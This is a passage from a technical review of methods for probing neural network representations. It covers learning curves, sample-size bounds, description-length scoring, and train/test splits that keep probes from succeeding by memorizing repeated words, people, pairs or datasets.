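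A second experiment, on the relation task with ELMo, gives a stronger reason not to compare representations at only one small training size. ELMo's static word vectors have 512 entries, and its first contextual layer has 1,024. The contextual layer scored higher than the static vectors at every training size. Kunz and Kuhlmann then joined each static vector to a copy of itself, which doubles its length but adds no information. The duplicated vectors scored higher than the contextual layer at training sizes up to 2,048. After full training, the duplication made almost no difference (72.91% against 72.73%), and the contextual layer scored much higher, at 85.74%.

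The probable cause is that the probe learns faster from duplicated vectors. If *x* appears twice, the probe computes *w*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*, which equals (*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>)*x*. Each training step moves both weights in the same direction, so their sum moves about twice as far as a single weight would. If training stops after few steps, the probe therefore looks better on the duplicated vectors. Weight decay would have a similar effect, because the penalty on a total weight of *w* is *w*<sup>2</sup> for a single copy but only 2(*w*/2)<sup>2</sup>, or half as much, when two copies share it. Before comparing representations on small training sets, a researcher should scale them alike, tune the learning rate and regularization separately for each, and train every probe until it stops improving.

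### What a learning curve adds

Kunz and Kuhlmann recommend plotting accuracy against the number of training examples. The plot shows whether the higher-scoring of two representations changes with the number of examples, and whether accuracy is still rising at the largest size. If it is, a low score may only reflect a shortage of data.

*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026), a study of models that generate human movement, nearly reached the wrong conclusion because its pilot lacked such a curve. The pilot used 52 prompts for training and 12 for testing, and a baseline with a single feature predicted dynamic balance better than the best layer probe (0.832 to 0.814). The layer probe uses 512 features and so needs more training data. It overtook the baseline somewhere between 52 and 100 training prompts. The pilot's 12 test prompts were also too few to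 establish which was better.

The same study compared the layer probe with a probe on the model's own estimate of the motion. For dynamic balance, the estimate probe did better at every size from 50 prompts up, but its lead shrank from 0.060 at 100 prompts to 0.026 at 200, so the layer probe might catch up with more data. For the rate at which a jumping figure falls, the layer probe did better throughout, by 0.113 at 50 prompts, 0.076 at 100 and 0.075 at 186. The study concludes that a lead is evidence about the model only if it persists as data grows. This rule is sensible provided that the test items are new, because a lead that comes from memorization can also persist if the same items keep recurring.

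Learning curves may also be regular enough to predict. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), from Anthropic, describes monitoring probes trained on 20 language models, with between 32 and a million labels for each. Probe error (1 − AUROC) fell towards a floor as the number of labels increased. For larger models, the floor was lower and the error fell faster. The difference between two models at one number of labels may therefore not hold at another.

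Accuracy on all test words is not enough to tell learning from memorizing, because it rises with more training data in both cases. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, going from 1% of the training data to all of it added 11.1 points for random static vectors, which the probe had to memorize, and only 0.9 for the language model's vectors on the same task and words. A steep curve can therefore indicate memorization, but a hard task such as supertagging also produces one, so the curve needs to be compared with that of a lookup table or random vectors. Separate curves for seen and unseen words show the difference more directly.

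### Rankings that depend on size and classifier

*How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych, 2020) is the largest check of how much these choices matter. It compares seven encoders that turn an English sentence into one vector, using nine probing tasks, four types of classifier and six training sizes from 2,000 to 100,000 examples. For each pair of setups, it correlates the seven encoders' scores. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise and fall together, and one near 0 that one setup's results don't help predict the other's.

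When only the training set size changed, the average correlation was 0.81 for logistic regression, 0.84 for MLPs and 0.85 for random forests (which combine many decision trees), but 0.67 for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent. The least similar pairs of sizes had correlations of 0.50 for logistic regression and 0.42 for MLPs. Changing the classifier could lower the correlation further. It averaged 0.79 between logistic regression and MLPs, but only 0.20 between logistic regression and naive Bayes.

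Eger and colleagues looked for the setups whose rankings best matched the consensus of all the others. Logistic regression with 10,000 examples matched best, and several other setups came close. The least stable sizes were 2,000 and 100,000 examples, and 100,000 is the default in SentEval, the toolkit they used.

This is weaker evidence against 100,000 examples than it seems. Neighbouring sizes tend to give similar results, and the smallest and largest sizes have neighbours on only one side, so they would probably agree least with the rest in any range. Seven encoders are also few for a correlation, and Eger and colleagues counted every correlation with a *p*-value above 0.2 as zero, which exaggerates disagreement. They also warn against mistaking their region of stability for a "region of truth", since most setups could agree on a ranking because their probes all memorize the same words.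 The study is better evidence that a ranking from one size and one classifier is provisional, and a researcher can easily test such a ranking by repeating the comparison at a few other sizes.

### Estimating the sample size in advance

*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to calculate how much data is needed to compare two probing setups. The researcher first runs a small pilot study with both setups and measures the difference in accuracy, *d*. A generalization bound then gives the number of training examples at which the error from limited data should be smaller than *d*. Finally, simulations check whether the statistical power at that size (the chance that a test will detect a real difference) reaches the usual target of 0.8.

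The bound treats a probe as one choice from a finite set *F* of possible classifiers. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the classifier that does best on *n* training examples has a true error rate within

√(2(ln |*F*| + ln(2/*δ*)) / *n*)

of the best classifier in *F*. The required *n* therefore grows with 1/*d*<sup>2</sup>. For logistic regression on BERT, the recommended training sizes work out at about 384/*d*<sup>2</sup>, so a difference of 0.131 calls for some 22,000 examples and a difference of 0.034 for about 325,000.

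These sizes are based on a miscount of *F*, the number of classifiers. A linear probe on vectors of *D* numbers has *D* + 1 weights, and a computer typically stores each in 32 bits, which allows 2<sup>32</sup> values per weight. The weights vary independently, so *F* is (2<sup>32</sup>)<sup>*D*+1</sup>, but the preprint multiplies 2<sup>32</sup> by *D* + 1.

With *D* = 4,096, ln |*F*| is about 30 under the preprint's count and about 90,900 under the correct one. For *n* = 65,536 and *δ* = 0.05, the preprint's count gives a bound of 0.032 with the natural logarithms that the formula requires, or 0.039 with the base-2 logarithms that the preprint's recommended sizes imply. The correct count gives about 1.67, which guarantees nothing because two error rates can't differ by more than 1. Reducing this bound to 0.039 would take about 120 million examples, and the recommendation of 22,000 examples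 for BERT would become roughly 8 million.

Kunz and Kuhlmann had looked to learning theory for the opposite limit, a number of examples too small for a probe to learn the task, and found only rules of thumb. Probes of ordinary size have neither a guaranteed minimum number of examples nor a number guaranteed to be enough.

The power simulations do not depend on the bound, so the correction does not affect them. They use McNemar's test, which counts only the test examples that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. If only the first probe is right on 60 of 1,000 test examples and only the second is right on 40, the statistic is (60 − 40)<sup>2</sup>/(60 + 40), or 4, just above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 250 test examples and the same proportions, the statistic would be 1, so the same 2-point difference in accuracy would not be significant.

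Zhu and colleagues kept four training examples for every test example and found that the necessary size varied greatly:

| Comparison | Task | Training examples | Test examples | Enough power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and a copy damaged by training on scrambled text | Were two neighbouring words swapped? | 1,024 | 256 | Yes |
| BERT and GloVe (static word vectors) | Past or present tense | 4,096 | 1,024 | No |
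| BERT and GloVe | Past or present tense | 16,384 | 4,096 | Yes |
| Logistic regression and an MLP, both on BERT | Were two neighbouring words swapped? | about 65,600 | about 16,400 | No |

According to the published abstract, the estimates have sufficient power. This is true for the first two pairs of encoders, but the test is lenient because any large enough number would have passed, and most of the recommended sizes are at least ten times what the simulations needed. The recommendations also vary with the pilot. For BERT and GloVe, they range from 158,000 to 4.6 million examples, because the difference in one pilot happened to be only 0.009 and the formula squares it.

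The simulations support a simpler procedure, in which researchers draw subsets of increasing size from the data they already have, compare the two setups on each, and collect more data only if the power is still too low. Holding the test set fixed and varying only the training set would improve on the original design, where both grow together and either could cause a gain in power. High power only makes a test likely to detect a difference between the setups, whatever its cause. If one representation makes words easier to identify, its probe may score higher by memorizing, and a larger sample will make that misleading result more statistically significant.

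## Scoring a probe by description length

Zhang and Bowman had to cut the training data, and Hewitt and Liang had to restrict the probe, before accuracy clearly separated real results from baselines. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed replacing accuracy with the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels. This number is low only if a probe predicts the labels well and is either simple or quick to learn.

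### From cross-entropy to bits

Suppose Alice has *n* representations *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub> and their labels *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>n</sub>, while Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. The uniform code treats all *K* possible labels as equally likely, so each label takes log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits, or about 5.5 bits for 45 part-of-speech tags.

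A probe that both of them have lets her do better. In an efficient code, a label with probability *p* costs −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. If the probe gives the right tag a probability of 0.9, sending it costs 0.15 bits, and if the probability is 0.01, it costs 6.6 bits. The total is

−Σ<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*y*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>i</sub>),

which is the cross-entropy loss that probes already minimize in training, measured in bits.

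But Bob does not have Alice's trained probe. If she could train it on all the labels and give it to him without counting the bits, a probe that had memorized every label would reduce the description length to zero, even for random labels. Bob would be getting the labels through the probe's weights, so the description length has to account for the probe too.

### The variational code

One of Voita and Titov's two methods, the variational code, charges for the weights directly:

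*L*<sub>var</sub> = KL(*β* ‖ *α*) − E<sub>*θ*~*β*</sub>[Σ<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>i</sub>)].

Here *θ* stands for the probe's weights, and *p*<sub>θ</sub> gives the label probabilities of a probe with those weights. The prior *α* is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and *β* is the distribution Alice learns in training. The divergence KL(*β* ‖ *α*) is the average of log<sub>2</sub> *β*(*θ*) − log<sub>2</sub> *α*(*θ*) over weights drawn from *β*, and it is the description length of the probe in bits. The other term is the expected description length of the labels. Training adjusts *β* to minimize the sum.

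Describing each weight with a distribution instead of an exact value avoids encoding needless precision. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight that keeps the prior distribution adds no bits to the description length. Moving its mean to 1 adds 1.2 bits if its standard deviation shrinks to 0.5, and 6.6 bits if it shrinks to 0.01. A probe that stores thousands of separate labels probably needs many precise weights, while a simple rule can work with a few rough ones. Voita and Titov chose a prior that also favours removing hidden units, so the probe shrinks as it trains.

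### The online code

The online code never transmits the weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, random seed and training procedure, and Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block with the uniform code. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The length is

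*L*<sub>online</sub> = *t*<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *K* − Σ<sub>i=1</sub><sup>S−1</sup> Σ<sub>j=t<sub>i</sub>+1</sub><sup>t<sub>i+1</sub></sup> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>θ<sub>i</sub></sub>(*y*<sub>j</sub> | *x*<sub>j</sub>),

where *S* is the number of blocks, *t*<sub>i</sub> is the number of labels sent by the end of block *i*, and *θ*<sub>i</sub> are the weights after training on those *t*<sub>i</sub> labels. Alice pays for the probe through the early blocks, where it still predicts badly. The result is closely related to the area under a learning curve.

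An invented example has 16 tokens, four possible labels, and blocks of 4, 4 and 8 tokens. One probe learns a rule, giving the right label a probability of 0.5 after four examples and 0.9 after eight. The other probe can only memorize, so it gives the right label a probability of 0.9 for words it has trained on and 0.25 for new ones. One token in the second block and four in the third repeat a word from an earlier block.

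| Block | Training examples so far | Bits, probe that learns a rule | Bits, probe that memorizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 0 | 4 × 2 = 8.0 | 4 × 2 = 8.0 |
| 4 tokens | 4 | 4 × 1 = 4.0 | 1 × 0.15 + 3 × 2 = 6.2 |
| 8 tokens | 8 | 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 | 4 × 0.15 + 4 × 2 = 8.6 |
| Total | | 13.2 | 22.8 |

The uniform code needs 32 bits, so compression (the uniform length divided by the code length) is 2.4 for the rule and 1.4 for memorization. After training on all 16 tokens, the two probes could be equally accurate on new tokens of the same words, but their code lengths would still differ.

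Memorization shortens the code, considerably in a large corpus, because a word's label takes almost no bits to send after the first time. Suppose a million tokens belong to 40,000 word types, each with a random tag out of 45. Sending one tag per type takes about 220,000 bits, while the uniform code takes 5.5 million, so memorization alone compresses the labels by a factor of 25.

### Real tags and random labels on ELMo

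Voita and Titov tested both codes with Hewitt and Liang's data and control task, which gives each word type one random tag. The probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For the online code, they split the data into 11 blocks, ending at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100%. Each cell gives the result for real tags, then for the control task. Lengths are in kilobits, and the uniform code would take about 5,100.

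| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (static) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 1, accuracy on real tags and on the control task's random labels differs by less than 6 points, but the code for the random labels is more than five times as long. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real tags, yet the random labels take over 60% more bits. The variational method also pruned the layer 1 probe much more heavily for real tags, keeping 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers, compared with 272 and 260 for random labels.

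With the online code, the control task's labels still compress about tenfold at layer 1 and seventeenfold at layer 0, although the probe can only have memorized them. High compression is therefore evidence of encoded grammar only when compared with a baseline. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which applies the online code to a time-series model, requires that a selective probe fail to compress its control task at all, a standard none of the ELMo probes would meet.

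Description length does not settle which ELMo layer represents part of speech better. Layer 1 gives a shorter code for real tags, by 19 kilobits with the online code, but memorizing random labels from layer 1 also takes about 200 fewer kilobits. As with accuracy, layer 1's advantage on real tags may come partly from making words easier to recognize.

### Trained and untrained encoders

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that had random weights in its contextual layers but kept the trained static vectors. They used seven tasks. The table gives the results for layer 1, with online code lengths in kilobits.

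| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, untrained | Code, trained | Code, untrained | Code, static vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 192 | 294 | 462 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4 | 77.6 | 570 | 1,081 | 1,149 |
| Dependency relation | 94.0 | 90.3 | 74 | 106 | 175 |
| Type of named entity | 95.0 | 93.5 | 27 | 35 | 40 |
| Semantic role | 91.9 | 84.4 | 212 | 365 | 381 |
| Coreference (same referent or not) | 92.9 | 90.7 | 51 | 65 | 60 |
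| Relation between two nouns | 75.2 | 69.1 | 8.8 | 11.8 | 15.9 |

The trained encoder has the shorter code on every task. On part-of-speech tagging, the untrained encoder's accuracy is only 2.1 points lower, but its code is 53% longer. Much of this contrast comes from the choice of scale, and reporting error rates instead of accuracy would have made the difference as visible. The error rate on the same task nearly doubles, from 2.2% to 4.3%, and on four of the seven tasks it grows by a larger factor than the code length does.

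The two codes mostly agree. For coreference at layer 2, however, the variational code is shorter for the untrained encoder (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits), while the online code is clearly shorter for the trained one (55 against 65). For named entities and for relations between nouns, the variational code is shorter at layer 1 and the online code is slightly shorter at layer 2. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports a much larger disagreement on image classification, where variational codes compressed far worse than online ones. Voita and Titov suspect that the particular variational method caused this. The online code is the safer choice for most researchers, since it also works with an ordinary probe.

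An untrained baseline is just as necessary with bits as with accuracy. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, used the online code to measure how well BERT, RoBERTa and other models encode the gender of people in 396,347 biographies. At a layer near the end of each network, gender compressed better from the untrained encoder than from the trained one. An untrained encoder has learned nothing about gender, so its probe presumably relied on recognising particular words. In the final layer the trained models compressed gender best. (Their formula for compression is the online length divided by the uniform length, the inverse of the usual ratio, although they discuss higher values as better.)

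### Whether the method removes the need for tuning

Voita and Titov conclude that scoring a probe by description length does not require a search for probe settings. They repeated the ELMo experiment with ten MLPs that had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on random labels than on real tags in eight of the ten settings, while the code was shorter for real tags in all ten. At layer 1, the online code for real tags stayed between 87 and 96 kilobits.

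The control task's code length varied much more, from 477 to 790 kilobits. The ratio between the two tasks' code lengths therefore ranged from 5.4 to 8.8, so probe size still matters when the control task is used for comparison. All ten probes were MLPs, so these results don't show how a linear probe would compare. *Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021) describes a way to depend less on one design. Alice trains *M* kinds of model, uses the best one for each block, and sends log<sub>2</sub> *M* bits to tell Bob which it was. With four kinds of probe and Voita and Titov's 11 blocks, this adds only 20 bits.

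The amount of data is a more serious problem because it can reverse a ranking. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of data while keeping the part-of-speech task and the probe the same. With 461 examples, the code from ELMo's static layer was 12% shorter than the code from layer 1. With 474,838 examples, layer 1's code was 43% shorter. Kunz and Kuhlmann had found the same kind of reversal with accuracy, and these results show that it can still occur when the whole learning curve is added up.

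Whitney and colleagues propose surplus description length instead:

Σ<sub>i</sub> max(0, *L*(*i*) − *ε*),

where *L*(*i*) is the expected loss on new data after *i* training examples, and *ε* is a loss that the researcher considers good enough. The sum stops growing once the probe reaches *ε*. With *ε* = 0.1 and all the data, it was 2,765 for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2, while the static layer never reached the target. With 461 examples no layer did, so the method gave only lower bounds and no premature winner. The researcher now has to choose *ε*, though, and Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that the result still depends on the probe and how it is trained.

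Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, object that description length grows without limit as the dataset grows, because every additional label adds bits. Dividing by the uniform length keeps the figure finite, but compression still tends to rise with more data because later labels take fewer bits to encode. They prefer to plot how many bits per label the representation saves at each training set size. This saving can be negative. For example, with little data on dependency relations, probes on BERT and similar models did worse than a guess based on label frequencies.

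Other choices affect the score too:

- **Blocks.** In the worked example, merging the last two blocks would lengthen the rule's code from 13.2 to 20 bits. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, obtained much shorter codes on image datasets by training continually instead of block by block. Code lengths from different schemes are therefore not comparable.
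- **The prior.** *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) calls the choice of prior in a variational code "seemingly arbitrary". A different prior changes the price of every weight.
- **Data order.** An unlucky first block makes the code longer, especially with small datasets. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, recommend using the same order in every comparison or averaging over several.

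Even with all of these fixed, code length can fail to reflect real differences between encoders. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) reports that versions of CoVe, an older encoder, had indistinguishable code lengths on a phrase-labelling task, although their own losses ranged from 1.9 to 2.5.

### Repeated items still shorten the code

The online code tests the probe on new tokens in each block, but those tokens may be words the probe has already seen. It can then use memorized labels, just as it can on an ordinary test set. Agreement between compression and accuracy is therefore weak evidence that either is reliable. In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues tested 59 language models on 208 datasets with linear probes and found a correlation of 0.64 between compression and the probes' ordinary scores. Memorized labels would raise both measures, so the correlation is not the strong support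 for the ordinary scores that they take it to be.

Exact copies of a vector are a worse problem than repeated words. In *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, Astrach and Pinter (2025) used the online code to test whether models that inflect words encode features of speech sounds, such as voicing. They had few distinct sounds, so they trained the models from several random starts and then oversampled the vectors threefold. If copies of one vector landed in different blocks, the probe could memorise the label of one copy and reuse it for the next. Their control with shuffled labels gave compressions below 1.0, but if they shuffled after copying, that result could not rule out such memorisation.

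Subtracting the loss that remains after training does not solve the problem either. Donoway and colleagues use the online code to study whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that a language model already has or teaches it a new one, and they say that description length does not cleanly separate the two. Their alternative, excess description length, is the online code length minus *n* times the final model's average loss on test data. They prove that the expected excess is zero when every example has an independent random label, but a model that memorized the labels of a control task would have a positive excess.

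Keeping all tokens of a word in one block removes the advantage of memorizing. In the worked example, the memorizing probe would then need the full 32 bits, while the rule would still need 13.2. The same precaution helps when probes are scored by plain accuracy, which can also separate trained from untrained encoders once the test set contains no repeated items.

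## Choosing the split between training and test data

Memorized labels can help a probe on the test set only if the test examples share something with the training examples, such as a word, the person a question is about, a prompt template, or the habits of the people who compiled the dataset. A group split keeps all examples that share one of these features in the same set, so the choice of feature determines which kinds of memorization the test can detect.

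The table lists the main options, roughly from the loosest to the strictest.

| Split | What it keeps out of the test set | What can still recur | Cost in representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random by token | The same occurrence of a word | The sentence, the word, the document | None |
| By sentence | The sentence | Words, names, templates, documents | Almost none |
| By word type | The word | Inflected forms, subwords, templates | Each very common word is missing from one side |
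| By pair or template | Other versions of the same question or wording | Words, names, facts | Fewer independent examples |
| By entity | The person, place or company | Templates, kinds of question | Groups of uneven size, and fewer of them |
| By topic or dataset | The topic's vocabulary, the compilers' habits | Common words | Label frequencies change, and there are few groups |
| By difficulty | Examples as easy as those in training | Words, names, templates | The test set is unrepresentative on purpose |

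The order is only rough, because a stricter split can fail to rule out a kind of memorization that a looser one does. For example, a researcher who holds out people but writes every question from the same five templates has not tested the probe on new wording.

A random split by token is rarely justified for contextual vectors. Suppose a probe predicts whether a statement is true from any one of its ten tokens, and 80% of all tokens go into training. For a given test token, the chance that none of the other nine tokens in its statement are in the training set is 0.2<sup>9</sup>, or about one in two million. The probe has therefore almost certainly trained on the answer for that statement. Splitting by sentence removes this problem with almost no extra effort, but most words in the test sentences will still appear in the training sentences.

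### New words with familiar endings

For their letter-counting probes, Datta and colleagues split the data by word type, with 70% of the words in the training set and 15% each in the development and test sets. The choice of split is important because they wrote several prompts for each word. With five prompts per word and a random split by prompt, 99% of the test prompts would contain a word from the training set.

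The probes were more than 80% accurate at most layers when they read the last token of the word. Another reason Datta and colleagues give for omitting control tasks is that a token's identity does not reveal its spelling.

Memorizing pieces of words can still help a probe, because a word's letter count is the sum of the counts in its pieces. Suppose a model splits "colonization" and "vaporization" so that both end in the token "ization". Each word has two *i*'s, both in the ending. If one word is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a probe that has learned to answer "two" for vectors with this ending will be right about the test word without reading any letters. The token's identity doesn't reveal its spelling, but the probe can learn the count from the training labels.

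This objection mostly does not apply to a second experiment in the same study, in which the probes counted letters within single tokens and the training and test sets contained different tokens. Accuracy was even higher, above 90% in the early layers of Qwen2.5-3B. This is good evidence that the models encode the spelling of tokens. For whole words, a control task with one random label per final token would still be informative, as would a split that puts all words with the same final token in the same set.

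In that study, each word appeared in a fixed prompt. With ordinary sentences, splitting by word type separates the training and test data less completely, because the withheld words still appear in the training sentences as context for other words.

### How a leak can push accuracy below chance

Repeated items can also lower a probe's score. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect when a passage contradicts what the model remembers. The training data, NQ-Swap, contain two versions of each example, one with a passage that supports the correct answer and one in which a wrong name of the same kind replaces that answer. When Yen split the 852 rows at random, accuracy on the held-out rows at layer 8 was 0.244, far below the 0.5 that guessing would give. Keeping both versions of each example on the same side of the split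 raised it to 0.56.

A toy dataset of five pairs shows how this happens. Eight of the ten rows go into training and two into the test set.

| Pair | Version without conflict | Version with conflict | Probe's answer for the test row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training | Test | "No conflict" (wrong) |
| 2 | Training | Training | |
| 3 | Training | Training | |
| 4 | Test | Training | "Conflict" (wrong) |
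| 5 | Training | Training | |

The two versions of a pair have almost the same vector because they share the question and most of the passage. A probe that has memorized "no conflict" for one version of pair 1 gives the same answer for the other, which has the opposite label by construction. In eight out of nine random splits, the two test rows come from different pairs, so the other version of each is in the training data and the probe gets both wrong. In the ninth, they come from the same pair, so the probe gives both the same answer and gets one right. The probe's expected accuracy is 1/18, or about 6%. With many pairs and 80% of the rows in training, it would be 10%.

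Pairs that are entirely in the training set counteract this effect, because the probe can fit them only by finding the small difference between the two versions. If a layer encodes the conflict clearly, that difference can outweigh the resemblance. The leak therefore distorts scores most at layers that encode the property weakly, which also distorts comparisons between layers. When pairs were kept together, the best layer scored about 0.88.

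Whether a leak raises or lowers accuracy depends on how labels are distributed within a group. A probe that copies the label of a training example from the same group is right only when the two examples share a label. Copying therefore raises accuracy on the variants of "dog" in a vocabulary, which always share a label, and lowers it on Yen's pairs, whose members always have different labels.

A small balanced dataset can have the same effect without explicit pairs. The forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* describes probes for combinations of unrelated features in LLaMA-2-13B. As a baseline, its author shuffled the model's weights and retrained the probes, and some scored below 50%. A reader asked how any reasonable training method could produce that result.

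The author's explanation is that a probe could easily pick up accidental associations, because the vectors had 5,120 entries and there were only 1,500 statements about cities and 1,500 negated ones. When a split of a balanced dataset puts more of the true statements about a place in training, it leaves more of the false ones for testing. Suppose ten statements mention India and five of them are true. If all five true statements and three of the false ones land in training, the probe may learn that statements about India tend to be true. The two left for testing are both false, so the probe would tend to get them wrong.

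The negated statements may have added to the problem. "The city of Beijing is in China" and "The city of Beijing is not in China" have opposite labels, and a random split can put one in the training data and the other in the test data, as it did with Yen's.

The author then ran the probes on 10,000 machine-generated inputs, mainly to check that a larger dataset would not give such scores. One commenter suggested drawing both the training and test sets from the full dataset with replacement. This breaks the link between a surplus in one set and a shortage in the other but, as the commenter acknowledged, the same statement can then appear in both sets. Keeping all statements about a country in the same set avoids both problems.

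Accuracy well below chance is a sign that something is wrong with the split. A leak between training and test examples with the same label can go unnoticed because it only raises the probe's accuracy.

### Holding out people

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, measured how much a probe can gain from familiar names when predicting whether a language model had correctly answered a question about a scientist. Their dataset, ScientistQA, has several questions about each person, so a random split puts most people in both the training and test data. They compared an MLP probe with their own keyword method, which deletes influential words from the question and applies a logistic regression to the resulting changes in the model's scores and activations.

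The table gives AUROC. "Known" questions are those for which the model knows the relevant facts about both candidate answers.

| Model | Questions | MLP, random split | MLP, new people | Keyword method, random split | Keyword method, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Known | 0.904 | 0.765 | 0.917 | 0.908 |
| Llama | All | 0.808 | 0.626 | 0.819 | 0.794 |
| Mistral | Known | 0.867 | 0.681 | 0.846 | 0.824 |
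| Mistral | All | 0.788 | 0.585 | 0.789 | 0.739 |
| Qwen | Known | 0.863 | 0.713 | 0.887 | 0.861 |
| Qwen | All | 0.783 | 0.565 | 0.768 | 0.720 |

The MLP's score drops by 14 to 22 points when it is tested on new people, while the keyword method's drops by 1 to 5. Presumably a model that is wrong once about a scientist is often wrong about the same scientist again, so the name is a useful clue when that scientist appears in both the training and test data. With a random split, the MLP beats the keyword method on Mistral's known questions and on Qwen's full set, but with new people it trails by at least 14 points in every row.

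The exact sizes of these losses are uncertain because the scores for new people come from five-fold cross-validation and the others from single held-out sets. The paper's text also gives different scores for the MLP on Llama with new people (0.730 and 0.646), and it describes the comparison as complete only for Llama. None of these problems is likely to explain losses this large in all six rows.

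### Holding out topics

Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, compared random splits with splits by topic. They trained linear probes on eight encoders, using 25,492 arguments on eight topics, such as gun control and nuclear energy. The training and test sets had the same sizes under both splits, so a drop in the score could not come from less data. The score is macro-F<sub>1</sub>, the unweighted average of the F<sub>1</sub> scores for each category.

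| Task | Average change with new topics | Test items seen in training, same topics | Test items seen in training, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | −0.5 | 86% | 81% |
| Dependency relation | −1.2 | 85% | 78% |
| Type of named entity | −4.5 | 65% | 51% |
| Stance (for, against or neutral) | −11.0 | | |

The small drop for part of speech is weak evidence against memorization, because 81% of the test words had occurred in training even when the topics were new. On the other 19%, five of the encoders scored on average 14 points lower than on the whole test set. Some of that gap exists because rare words are harder, but the average over all words doesn't show the gap.

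The drop for named entities has a different cause. More than half of the amounts of money in the data come from a single topic. When the probes were tested on new topics, the score for amounts of money fell from 96.5 to 0.0 with the encoder DeBERTa, from 95.6 to 35.0 with BART and from 95.0 to 55.6 with ALBERT. If all 17 categories count equally, this category lowers the overall named-entity score by about 5.7, 3.6 and 2.3 points, compared with total drops of 6.4, 3.4 and 2.8 points. A shortage of training examples for one category therefore accounts for nearly all of the decline. On a second dataset, of tweets about company mergers, the average drop for named entities was only 0.9 points.

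Stance is the hardest case to interpret because its labels depend on the topic. Praise for gun ownership counts as "against" in a debate about gun control, but learning this does not help a probe classify arguments about nuclear energy. The split also affects how encoders rank on stance. Of the eight encoders, BART was the best on topics seen in training and third on new ones.

Larger models did not close the gap. Averaged over the four tasks, it was 4.6 points for ALBERT (12 million parameters), 7.2 for Llama 2 (13 billion) and 8.8 for Pythia (12 billion). A version of Pythia trained on text without duplicates had a gap of 6.2 points.

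### Holding out whole datasets

Recent work on truth and hallucination probes often tests them on a dataset not used in training. Bhandari and colleagues also kept training and test questions separate, so their results show the effect of changing the dataset. On Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary probe for correct answers had an AUROC of 0.769 on new questions from the training dataset, TriviaQA, but 0.654 on HaluEval and 0.541 on PopQA. The version that appends "True" or "False" to each answer scored 0.759, 0.745 and 0.653 on the same three datasets.

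On TriviaQA, the ordinary probe looks slightly better but evidently depends more on features of that dataset. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to clues such as answer length, which their balanced labels make useless. The two probes also use different tokens, so the difference may not be due entirely to the labels.

How well a probe transfers from one dataset to another can vary greatly by task. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes hallucination probes trained on RAGTruth and tested on HaluEval with four different models. On question answering, the AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943, which was higher than on RAGTruth for three of the four models. On summarization, it was 0.643 to 0.704, which was 0.10 to 0.17 lower than on RAGTruth, although RAGTruth contains summaries too. An average over datasets can hide differences of this size. *ICR Probe* (2025), for example, reports an average drop of 8.61%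 for its own method, compared with 10.18% and 11.67% for two older ones.

A random split also makes results look more precise than they are. In *Latent Undertow*, the standard deviation of accuracy across folds was about 0.01 under ordinary five-fold cross-validation, but 0.25 to 0.30 when each fold was a whole dataset. Only 7 of the 29 datasets contain both labels. A random split puts examples from every dataset in both the training and test data, so a probe can label examples from the other 22 correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from.

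Researchers disagree about how well truth probes transfer. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a 2024 forum study, trained about 1,500 linear probes on Llama 2 13B with 18 datasets. It divides a probe's accuracy on a new dataset by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. From layer 13 on, this ratio was above 80% for 36% of the probes. That result may overstate how well the probes transfer, because guessing on a two-way question gives a ratio of 80% when the best accuracy is 62.5%, and the study does not list the best accuracies.

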